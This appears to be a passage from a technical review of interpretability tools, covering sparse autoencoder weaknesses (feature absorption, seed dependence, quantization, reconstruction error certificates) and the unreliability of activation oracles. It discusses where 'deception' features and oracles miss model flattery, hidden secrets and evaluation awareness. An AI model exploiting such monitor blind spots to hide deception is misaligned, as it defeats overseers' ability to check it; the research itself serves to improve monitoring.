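This happens because training pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a direction u and "lion" by a direction v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "lemon" is then u, and the activation for "lion" is u + v, because "lion" also starts with L. The obvious solution is one feature for each direction. Both features then have a value of 1 on "lion", so a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature values is 2λ.

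The SAE can do better. It can give the "lion" feature the direction (u + v)/√2, which already includes the L, and keep the L feature silent on "lion":

| | Value of the L feature | Value of the "lion" feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lemon" | 1 | 0 | λ |
| "lion", separate features | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| "lion", with absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Absorption works because the word "lion" always starts with L, so the SAE never has to represent the "lion" direction without the "starts with L" direction. The approximation is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption uses one fewer active feature, so training favours it. In a TopK SAE, this also frees one of the K places.

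The L feature is still precise, since every word that activates it starts with L, and someone who looked at its strongest examples would label it correctly. It misses L words only where the SAE has a more specific feature. Similarly, a "deception" feature could fail to activate on insider trading if the SAE had a separate feature for that. The test with similar passages would probably not reveal this, because it builds new passages from examples that activated the feature, which don't include absorbed cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against taking an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

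### Other random seeds, other features

An SAE's features also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the same direction.

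Only 42% of the features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of 131,000 features, only 30% were. When nine SAEs were trained for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. SAEs that penalize the total size of the values agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement with smaller SAEs that used this penalty.

Shared features had better labels on average, but some unmatched features were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

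These results weaken claims about the language model itself. If an SAE has no feature for deception, an SAE trained with another seed might have one, so the missing feature is poor evidence that the model has no such concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. A feature can still be a good detector. If feature 4,172 has 90% precision on labelled replies, it has that precision whether or not another seed would have produced it.

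### Rounding the model's weights

Companies often compress a language model before deploying it by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. They usually judge the result by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, for which lower is better. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features survive this. He kept the SAE fixed, ran the same text through the original and the compressed model, and correlated each feature's values in the two runs. He counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

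| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of the features fell below the threshold. At 6 bits, perplexity was only slightly worse, but almost half of the features fell below the threshold. Oddly, perplexity got worse at 8 bits and better at 7, which suggests that small changes in it mean little. These results support Duan's point that a team can't infer from nearly unchanged perplexity that the features still work.

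The damage at 6 bits was moderate, because no feature's correlation fell below 0.5. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 may still be active on mostly the same texts, so its precision and sensitivity could be nearly unchanged. But a correlation doesn't change if all the values are multiplied by the same positive number. A feature that counts as surviving might have values half as large as before, and a threshold or table of probabilities from the original model would then be wrong.

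Features with weak activations were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak values survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Duan used the simplest rounding method, while many deployed models use methods that reduce the error more carefully, so the 12.4% at 4 bits may not be typical of them. We also can't tell from this study whether SAE features are more fragile than probes, and Khatri did not test probes with compressed weights.

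### SAE features against probes

An SAE computes its features from the same activations that a probe reads, so it can't add information about the input, and it loses some because it only approximates those activations. It could still help if one of its features closely matches the target, because a classifier would then need few labels to find that feature. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama 3.1 8B.

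For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five kinds of classifier that used the raw activations, including an ordinary logistic probe. To measure what a researcher would gain from having SAE features as an extra option, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the SAE classifiers available and once without, and compared the results on test data.

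With plenty of training data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly. SAEs didn't help when training data were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. With some of the training labels flipped, an SAE classifier on its own did no better than the logistic probe. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE classifiers often did worse.

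The researchers also looked into why others had found an advantage for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight one on a single dataset, using the highest value of each feature over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE classifiers beat a probe that read only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the probes a way to use all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

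Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for single features that predict whether an answer is correct. Of the 24,576 features they examined from an SAE for GPT-2, 307 correlated significantly with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained more than 6% of the variance, while a linear probe explained over 35%.

This comparison favours the probe in two ways. The SAE was trained on layer 6, while probes for GPT-2 worked best at layer 11. The probe also combines all 768 numbers in an activation, so it would be fairer to compare it with a classifier that combines many SAE features. The result is good evidence against a single "correctness" feature in this SAE, but it doesn't show that the features together lack information about correctness.

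Tests on real models also can't show whether errors come from the SAE or the labels, because nobody knows which features the model really has. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Linear probes trained to detect these features had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.974, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. Some gap is expected because the probes had labels for two million activations and the SAE had none, but the result shows that SAEs make errors even when the right features exist.

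### Where SAE features do better

Some results favour SAEs. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using all of an SAE's features, reduced to active or inactive and combined over many tokens, beat probes on safety-relevant datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the probes in that study read only one token. Lamsiyah and colleagues think this may not be the whole explanation, because both studies examined ways of combining tokens and also differed in their models, data and choice of features. SAEs may still help on some kinds of task.

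A single SAE feature can also beat other simple detectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares SAE features for Gemma 3 4B with directions taken from the model's output matrix, which require no training. On four datasets, including news topics and people's occupations, the best single SAE feature averaged 0.891 and the best single direction averaged 0.837. The difference is larger than the margin of error, so training the SAE produced better individual detectors, but the comparison doesn't include a trained probe.

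Newer SAEs may narrow the gap with probes. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type that beats earlier SAEs on the classification tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but only marginally on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Both comparisons are between SAEs, so they don't show whether the new type matches a probe.

SAE features are learned without labels, which can be an advantage when the labels are bad. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of sentences that linguists had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than a logistic probe did, probably because the probe had learned some of the labeling errors. Over all the sentences, the feature and the probe agreed with the vote about equally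 often, so the feature must have agreed with it less often than the probe did on the undisputed ones.

SAE features can also help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature that responded mostly to full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, so a probe trained on the dataset could learn punctuation instead of authorship. They later found the same flaw by looking at where an ordinary probe was most active, but they first noticed it through the SAE feature. A feature with low sensitivity can still be useful for this kind of exploration, because the researcher goes on to check the idea in the data.

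### Checks before relying on a feature

The checks a feature needs depend on how it will be used. Someone who wants to find examples of deception for people to read only needs to know the feature's precision. They can estimate it by labeling a sample of the replies on which the feature is active, including those where it is only weakly active, which its automatically generated description may not fit. They don't need to label replies on which the feature is inactive.

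Before treating an inactive feature as evidence that a reply isn't deceptive, researchers need to know the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of deceptive replies that activate it. They must measure this on deceptive replies collected without using the feature. If they search for replies where the feature is active, it will seem to miss nothing. As with certified thresholds, it takes at least 59 independent examples to show with 95% confidence that the feature misses at most 5% of deceptive replies. The examples should include paraphrases, other languages and each specific kind of deception that matters, since absorption can stop the feature from activating on a whole kind.

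Trusting a feature's label requires testing it on examples designed to prove it wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider selected activating examples alone to be weak evidence for a label, and ask for difficult negative cases and tests that distinguish the feature from similar ones. For a "deception" feature, the negative cases could include an honest summary of a fraud trial or a novel in which a character lies. If the feature is active on them, it probably responds to deception as a topic. Han and colleagues ran such a test on a feature for locks in computer code, and the feature did not activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

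Converting a feature's activation into a probability requires labelled replies from the setting where the feature will be used, with activations computed using the same SAE and the same quantized version of the model. If the SAE is retrained or the model is quantized to a different number of bits, the calibration has to be repeated.

One can also use these labels to train an ordinary probe and compare it with the feature on the same test replies. If the probe detects more deception at the same false-positive rate, as the results on the 113 tasks suggest it often will, it makes a better alarm. None of these checks shows that the model uses the feature.

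## Does a sparse autoencoder preserve enough of the model to be read in its place?

Researchers often read all the active SAE features on an input together, as a summary of what the model has computed up to the SAE's layer. This summary can be incomplete even if labelled examples show that each feature detects what its name suggests. The SAE approximates an activation h by ĥ, and its features don't capture the difference h − ĥ. If the model's later layers use that difference, someone who reads only the features will miss part of what determines the output.

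### The substitution test

Researchers usually measure what is missing by running the model on ĥ instead of h. They run it up to the chosen layer, replace that layer's activations with the SAE's approximations, run the remaining layers as normal and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. The standard measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over many tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and one extra bit means the probability of the right token has typically halved.

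*SharedSAE* (2026) gives a common way to turn this into a score:

loss recovered = (L_mean − L_SAE) / (L_mean − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's approximations replace the activations at that layer, and L_mean is the loss when the average activation replaces each of them. A score of 1 means that the SAE's approximations don't increase the loss, and 0 means that they increase it as much as the average activation does.

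The score depends on the baseline. Suppose the loss is 4 bits for the model, 4.5 with the SAE and 9 with the average activation. The SAE then recovers 90% of the loss. If setting the activations to zero instead gives a loss of 14 bits, the same SAE recovers 95%. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average because it is closer to the activations that real text produces, and notes that it is also the stricter baseline.

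An SAE can score well and still make the model's predictions much worse when its reconstructions replace the original activations. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues found that this replacement can worsen predictions as much as cutting the model's pretraining compute to 10%. A good score on one kind of text also may not carry over to another. In *Line of Sight* (2025), an SAE for a model that reads images and text recovered about as much loss on image descriptions as SAEs for text-only models do on text. On multiple-choice questions about images, replacing the activations at every token made the model incoherent, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. The paper suggests that the questions were too different from the SAE's training data.

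### When 99.96% is not enough

A simpler measure, explained variance, is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, computed without looking at the model's predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this measure can be badly misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values at certain tokens, which can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction well then scores very well, however poorly it reproduces everything else.

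In GPT-2, one direction holds 97% of the variance. The SAEs left about 14% of the remaining 3% unexplained, which is only 0.4% of the total. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. This factor was about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAEs left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

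Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with this direction removed, then added it back to the output. In the substitution test, these SAEs damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of what an SAE leaves out of its reconstruction is predictable, so it isn't just random noise that readers could safely ignore. For SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear regression on the activation h explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error h − ĥ, depending on the SAE. Another regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

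The linearly predictable part probably includes features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as the SAE gets more features. With the number of active features fixed, the rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAE grew. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger won't remove it. A better method for choosing feature values lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but barely changed the part that isn't linearly predictable.

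The stubborn part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back during the substitution test, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Anyone who has h and ĥ can calculate the error exactly for each token, and could at least flag the tokens where it is unusually large.

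Specializing an SAE can reduce the predictable part of its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that this error had less linear structure.

However, an error of a given size does more damage if it lies in a direction that the model uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE approximation changes GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Most of this difference disappeared when the random directions resembled the variation among real activations, although this depended on the layer.

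### A certificate for the substitute

The substitution test gives an average over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn it into a guarantee about the population the sample came from. They use the SAE to derive an upper bound on the model's expected loss, and treat a low enough bound as evidence that the SAE preserves the model's predictive behaviour.

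On any text, the model's loss is at most the substitute's loss plus the absolute difference between the two, so the same bound holds for the averages.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal then restrict the substitute to features that became active somewhere in 2.24 million tokens of calibration text. This changes the substitute's output only on sequences that activate a feature outside that set. If such sequences make up a share η of all sequences, and no two losses can differ by more than Δ, the restriction changes the average loss by at most Δη.

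A loss has no upper limit if a model can give the right token a probability near zero, so they first mix the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the V tokens in its vocabulary:

p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/V

With α = 0.5 and Llama-3-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, every loss lies between about 1 and 17.97 bits. The width of this range is

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) = 16.97 bits

The last ingredient is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can fall below the true one. For N independent values in a range of width Δ, the shortfall is at most Δ√(ln(1/δ)/2N), except with probability δ. The certificate uses three sample averages and allows each a third of the total risk δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

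model's expected loss ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

where R̂ is the substitute's measured loss, ε̂ is the measured loss gap (the average absolute difference between the two losses) and η̂ is the measured share of sequences that need a feature outside the pool. The first square root appears twice because both R̂ and η̂ have sampling error. The second is for the loss gap, and it contains a 6 because the proof uses a two-sided version of the inequality.

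For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.05, the sampling terms are

2 × 16.97 × √(4.09/20,000) = 0.49 bits
16.97 × √(4.79/20,000) = 0.26 bits

The substitute's loss is 6.21 bits, the loss gap is 0.92, and the term for features outside the pool is 16.97 × 0.0029 = 0.05. Adding the sampling terms gives a bound of 7.92 bits (after rounding), compared with the model's measured loss of 5.29. Most of the difference comes from the loss gap, which is counted twice because the substitute's loss already includes it and the formula adds it again.

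### Results for three models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is log₂ V. They tested it on 32-token pieces of English web text and found that it was non-vacuous for all three models. All losses are in bits:

| | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
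| Model's measured loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Substitute's measured loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Direct bound on the model | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Certificate through the SAE | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter certificate | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

The stricter certificate has to hold for every possible pool of the same size at once, which greatly increases the sampling error. The researchers present it as a stress test and say ordinary certification doesn't need it. The sequence counts in the table are the first at which this stricter certificate beat a uniform guess. If the measured averages stayed the same, the ordinary certificate for Llama would need only about 60 sequences. The table doesn't establish which model is easiest to certify, because the SAEs and layers differ too.

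### Why depth matters for Llama

For Llama-3-8B, the result depends heavily on where the SAE goes. The last column shows the lowest value that the certificate could approach with unlimited test data, if the measured averages stayed the same:

| Layer | Substitute's loss | Loss gap | Same top token as the model | Certificate with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
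| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

Up to layer 16, the certificate stays above 16.97 bits, the value for a uniform guess. To find out why, the researchers compared the model with its substitute after each further layer of processing. The SAE's approximation was worse at early layers than at late ones. The layers that followed also amplified the error from early layers, whereas the error from late layers hardly grew. Late layers therefore do better partly because the SAE approximates them more closely, not only because fewer layers remain in which an error can grow.

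GPT-2 Small's ordinary certificates were similar from layer 0 to layer 10, and only the stricter version varied much with depth.

The Llama result is probably due more to this SAE and how the researchers ran it than to Llama's early layers. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained other SAEs for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Substituting one at layer 15 raised the loss by only 0.162, or about 0.23 bits if the figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The texts and loss measures differ, but this increase is still far smaller than the 5.45-bit gap at layer 16.

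One likely cause is that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 active features per token for every model in their layer-by-layer tests, although the Llama SAE was trained to use 192. With 16 features at layer 30, the stricter certificate needed about 774,000 sequences to beat a uniform guess. It needed 5,008 with 64 features and about 1,000 with 128.

The first token of each sequence may also contribute. Delisle and Tan found that Llama's enormous activations occur mainly there, and such activations draw the attention of later tokens. If the SAE approximates the first token badly, it could disturb every token after it, especially when many layers remain. This is a guess, and repeating the experiment with the first token's activation left unchanged would test it.

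These results also show why substitution tests should report each layer separately. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) concludes that its SAEs preserve two models' predictions at every layer because loss recovery, averaged over all layers, is high. The average can't establish this by itself, because it can be high even when a few layers have low recovery.

### How much the certificate proves

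Beating a uniform guess is a very low standard, because a predictor that ignored the context and gave each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in English would do so easily. The substitute at layer 20 meets this standard but agrees with the model's top choice only 36% of the time. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, its accuracy is 44%, compared with 63% for the model.

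Because the loss gap counts twice, an SAE for Llama can pass with a gap of up to (16.97 − 5.29)/2 = 5.8 bits, given enough data and a complete pool. With a gap that large, the substitute typically gives the right token less than a fiftieth of the probability the model gives it. The layer 16 SAE's gap is already under this limit. It fails only because about 5% of the test sequences need features outside the pool, which adds 0.88 bits, so more calibration text might make it pass.

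The term for missing features can be far too pessimistic. In one test on layer 30, the researchers removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 20 times in the calibration text. This raised the share of sequences needing a missing feature from 0.3% to 41% and the certificate from 7.92 to 14.78 bits, but the substitute's measured loss rose by only about 0.0001 bits.

The certificate is also looser than a direct bound on the model. For Llama, the certificate is 8.24 bits and the direct bound is 5.59. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this because a direct bound doesn't involve the SAE, so it would be just as tight if the SAE were useless. A direct bound on the substitute wouldn't apply to the original model. Their earlier paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), used much the same argument to explain why language models generalize to new text. The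 later paper drops that aim and addresses only whether the SAE preserves the model's predictions.

Their reason explains why the calculation must include the SAE, but it doesn't require a bound on the model's total loss. One could instead apply Hoeffding's inequality to the loss gap alone. With the same 10,000 sequences at layer 30, this gives an upper bound of 1.12 bits at 95% confidence (0.92 + 0.21, added before rounding). Their proof already contains a similar bound as a step. Bounding the gap answers the question about the SAE more directly, and a reader can judge whether 1.12 bits is acceptable without comparing it with a uniform guess.

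Both bounds assume that the test sequences are drawn independently from the same population as the text the SAE will be used on, so a result for short pieces of web text doesn't cover long conversations or an agent's tool calls. When the researchers tested corrupted text with the original pool of features, the certificates stayed non-vacuous with 15% of the tokens replaced at random and became vacuous on entirely random tokens. No model can beat a uniform guess at predicting uniformly random tokens, so the certificate would have to be vacuous there even for a perfect SAE. The second result therefore isn't evidence that the certificate detects a failing SAE.

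Even for text from the right population, the guarantee covers only an average. If deception is rare in the test text, an SAE could leave out everything the model represents about it and barely affect the average loss.

The certificate also doesn't show that any feature means what its label suggests, as the researchers acknowledge. When they randomly reassigned the feature values to other features, the loss gap increased greatly in all three models. The learned directions therefore matter for the approximation, but directions without clear meaning could give the same result. In an experiment with artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

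A good approximation also doesn't make it easier to predict the combined effect of several features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three simple language tasks. The variance an SAE left unexplained was almost unrelated to errors in predicting the direction of the features' combined effect, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

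## How much confidence do an activation oracle's answers deserve?

The user of a sparse autoencoder is limited to the features it has learned. An activation oracle instead accepts a question in plain English, such as "What is the secret word?", and replies in words. This is convenient, but the reply reads the same whether the answer came from the activations or was made up.

### How an oracle learns to read activations

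Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the basic design in 2024 under the name LatentQA. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they had a proprietary language model write prompts that gave the model under study some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. They recorded the studied model's activations on each prompt and fine-tuned a second model to answer the questions from those activations.

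Karvonen and colleagues kept this design but trained on more varied data. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. In more than half of its training examples, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the recorded tokens.

The oracle receives activations through the addition described in the first section. Suppose the oracle's own vector at a placeholder is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the recorded activation is (0, 200). The software rescales the activation to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to the oracle's vector to get (3, 9). A recorded activation of (0, 2) would give the same result. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues found that overwriting made the vectors grow enormously during training, by about five orders of magnitude according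 to Torrielli and colleagues.

Every question in the training data has a definite answer, and the oracle normally writes its most probable words, even when their probability is low. If it gives "moon" a probability of 0.15 and every other word less, it writes "moon", just as it would at 0.99. The training data may even encourage guessing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions ask for details of a prompt that are hard to retrieve from the activations, and an oracle can only guess at those.

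### Trouble on safety tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on models fine-tuned to have a secret or an odd behaviour. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on more ordinary situations, mostly with the model Qwen3 32B as it reasoned through problems. A language model judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic. One generic answer, "The model is uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation", fits almost any arithmetic problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

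Even a correct answer may reveal little about the model's internal state. Activations carry a lot of information about the nearby text, and the oracle's training included hundreds of thousands of examples of reconstructing that text. It can therefore recover the words "modular arithmetic" and answer that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, which anyone could guess from the text alone. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion.

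The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. The sample is tiny, but the result shows why a test needs a run without activations.

On three tasks where reconstructing the text doesn't help, the oracle did badly:

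- **Predicting a number.** Before the model answered an arithmetic problem, the oracle was supposed to name the answer. It kept saying 10 or 12, including when the answer was −8369.
- **Detecting flattery.** The model had changed its answer to suit the user without mentioning this in its reasoning. The oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training data.
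- **Noticing missing information.** The same words appeared in the model's reasoning after a complete problem and after one with a key fact removed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs.

The last two results are weaker than they look. The flattery test used only ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without, so its AUROC could easily be off by more than 0.1. The missing-information test didn't include a probe to check whether the activations at those words contained the relevant information.

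Bauer and colleagues, whose team includes Karvonen and Nanda, blame calibration for the poor result on flattery that Jakkli and colleagues reported. They found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On their own flattery task, the original oracle of Karvonen and colleagues had an accuracy of only 0.50, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The scores can therefore contain a useful signal that the written answer misses. But poor calibration doesn't explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROCs, which don't depend on the cutoff between "Yes" and "No". The two tests also used models of different sizes.

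Oracles did better when asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, but a language model could solve about half of those cases from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the reasoning in 15 cases so that the model changed course for a different reason, without changing the words at the point where the oracle read the activations. The oracle gave the new reason in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

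### Five ways to get a confidence

Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word task so that an oracle couldn't find the answer by rebuilding the nearby text (text inversion). Each of the 20 models under study has been fine-tuned to give hints about a different word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. No human or language model has to grade the oracle's answers. With 100 prompts per model and three questions for the oracle, there are 6,000 samples per method and oracle. The oracle reads the activations at the last ten tokens of the prompt. Without them, it could name the right word only one time in 20.

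The study compares five methods:

1. **Answer probability.** The oracle writes its most probable answer, and the confidence is the product of the probabilities of the answer word's tokens.
2. **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness. If 15 answers are "moon", the answer is "moon" and the confidence is 0.75.
3. **A written number.** After answering, the oracle replies to the question "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?"
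4. **Fixed labels.** The oracle must choose between "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". The software computes the probability of each label, and the probability of "very high" is the confidence.
5. **Forced choice.** The software computes the probability of each of the 20 candidate words as the answer and divides by their total. The highest result gives both the answer and the confidence.

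An earlier version of the study, from May 2026, covered only the two Qwen oracles and ranked agreement as the best calibrated of six methods. These are the current results, with ECE first and AUROC second in each cell of the lower rows:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most probable free answer | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
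| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement, temperature 1 | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Fixed labels | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

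The confidence number an oracle writes is no guide to whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.783 is just its error rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, the number was higher on average when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Torrielli and colleagues think the oracle inherited the tendency to write high numbers from ordinary chat models.

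The fixed labels recover some information about correctness from the same question, because the probability of "Very high" tended to be higher when the answer was right. "Very high" was the most probable label on nearly every sample, so reading only the top label would be no better than reading the number.

Forced choice is the best method for telling right answers from wrong ones. On every oracle, at least 90% of the answers in its more confident half were correct. The five methods rank in nearly the same order by AUROC on all four oracles, with only answer probability and agreement trading places. Their order by ECE varies, although Torrielli and colleagues say that the methods come in the same order on every oracle. Forced choice never has the lowest ECE in the table. Agreement has the lowest on Qwen3-8B, answer probability on Gemma-2-9B, and the fixed labels on the two larger oracles.

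The paper recommends agreement for free-text answers because its worst ECE across the four oracles at temperature 1 was 0.177, lower than the worst for any other free-text method. This is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know how a particular oracle behaves, but on three of the four oracles another free-text method was better calibrated.

They also tried three methods that use the injection itself. In one, they varied the strength of the added activation and checked whether the answer stayed the same. None of the three gave a more useful confidence estimate than agreement.

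### Why a list of candidates helps so much

Free-text answers suffer from what Torrielli and colleagues, following earlier work, call surface form competition. An oracle's probabilities sum to 1, so every possible wording takes probability away from the others. Suppose the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.30, "password" 0.20, "moon", which is one of 20 candidate answers, 0.15, and the other 19 candidates 0.05 in total. In free text, it writes "secret", which is just a word from the question. In a forced choice among the candidates, it picks "moon" with a confidence of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

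The errors fit this explanation. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and in 32% to 48% of those cases, depending on the oracle, the oracle chose the right word under forced choice. It also chose the right word in 23% to 30% of the cases where none of the 20 sampled answers had named it. Guessing from the list would be right only about 5% of the time, so the oracles had extracted information that their free-text answers left out.

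But dividing by the total also makes forced choice overconfident when the right answer isn't on the list. Suppose "moon" is missing from the list in the example, and "snow" has 0.04 of the remaining 0.05. Forced choice then picks "snow" with a confidence of 0.80, which is higher than the confidence it gave "moon" before. All the lists in the study contained the right word, so its figures don't cover this case. A low total before the division may be a warning sign. Here it falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

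The same problem affects questions with two options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* makes an oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", and the oracle will favour one even if the model's activations don't represent which situation the model is in.

### Setting the temperature

Confidence measured by agreement among an oracle's repeated answers depends on the sampling temperature. At a low temperature, the oracle gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement is close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. A higher temperature makes the answers vary more. For Gemma-2-9B, the expected calibration error was 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.177 at 1 and 0.040 at 1.75. The best temperature ranged from 1 for Qwen3-8B to 2 for Qwen3.6-27B.

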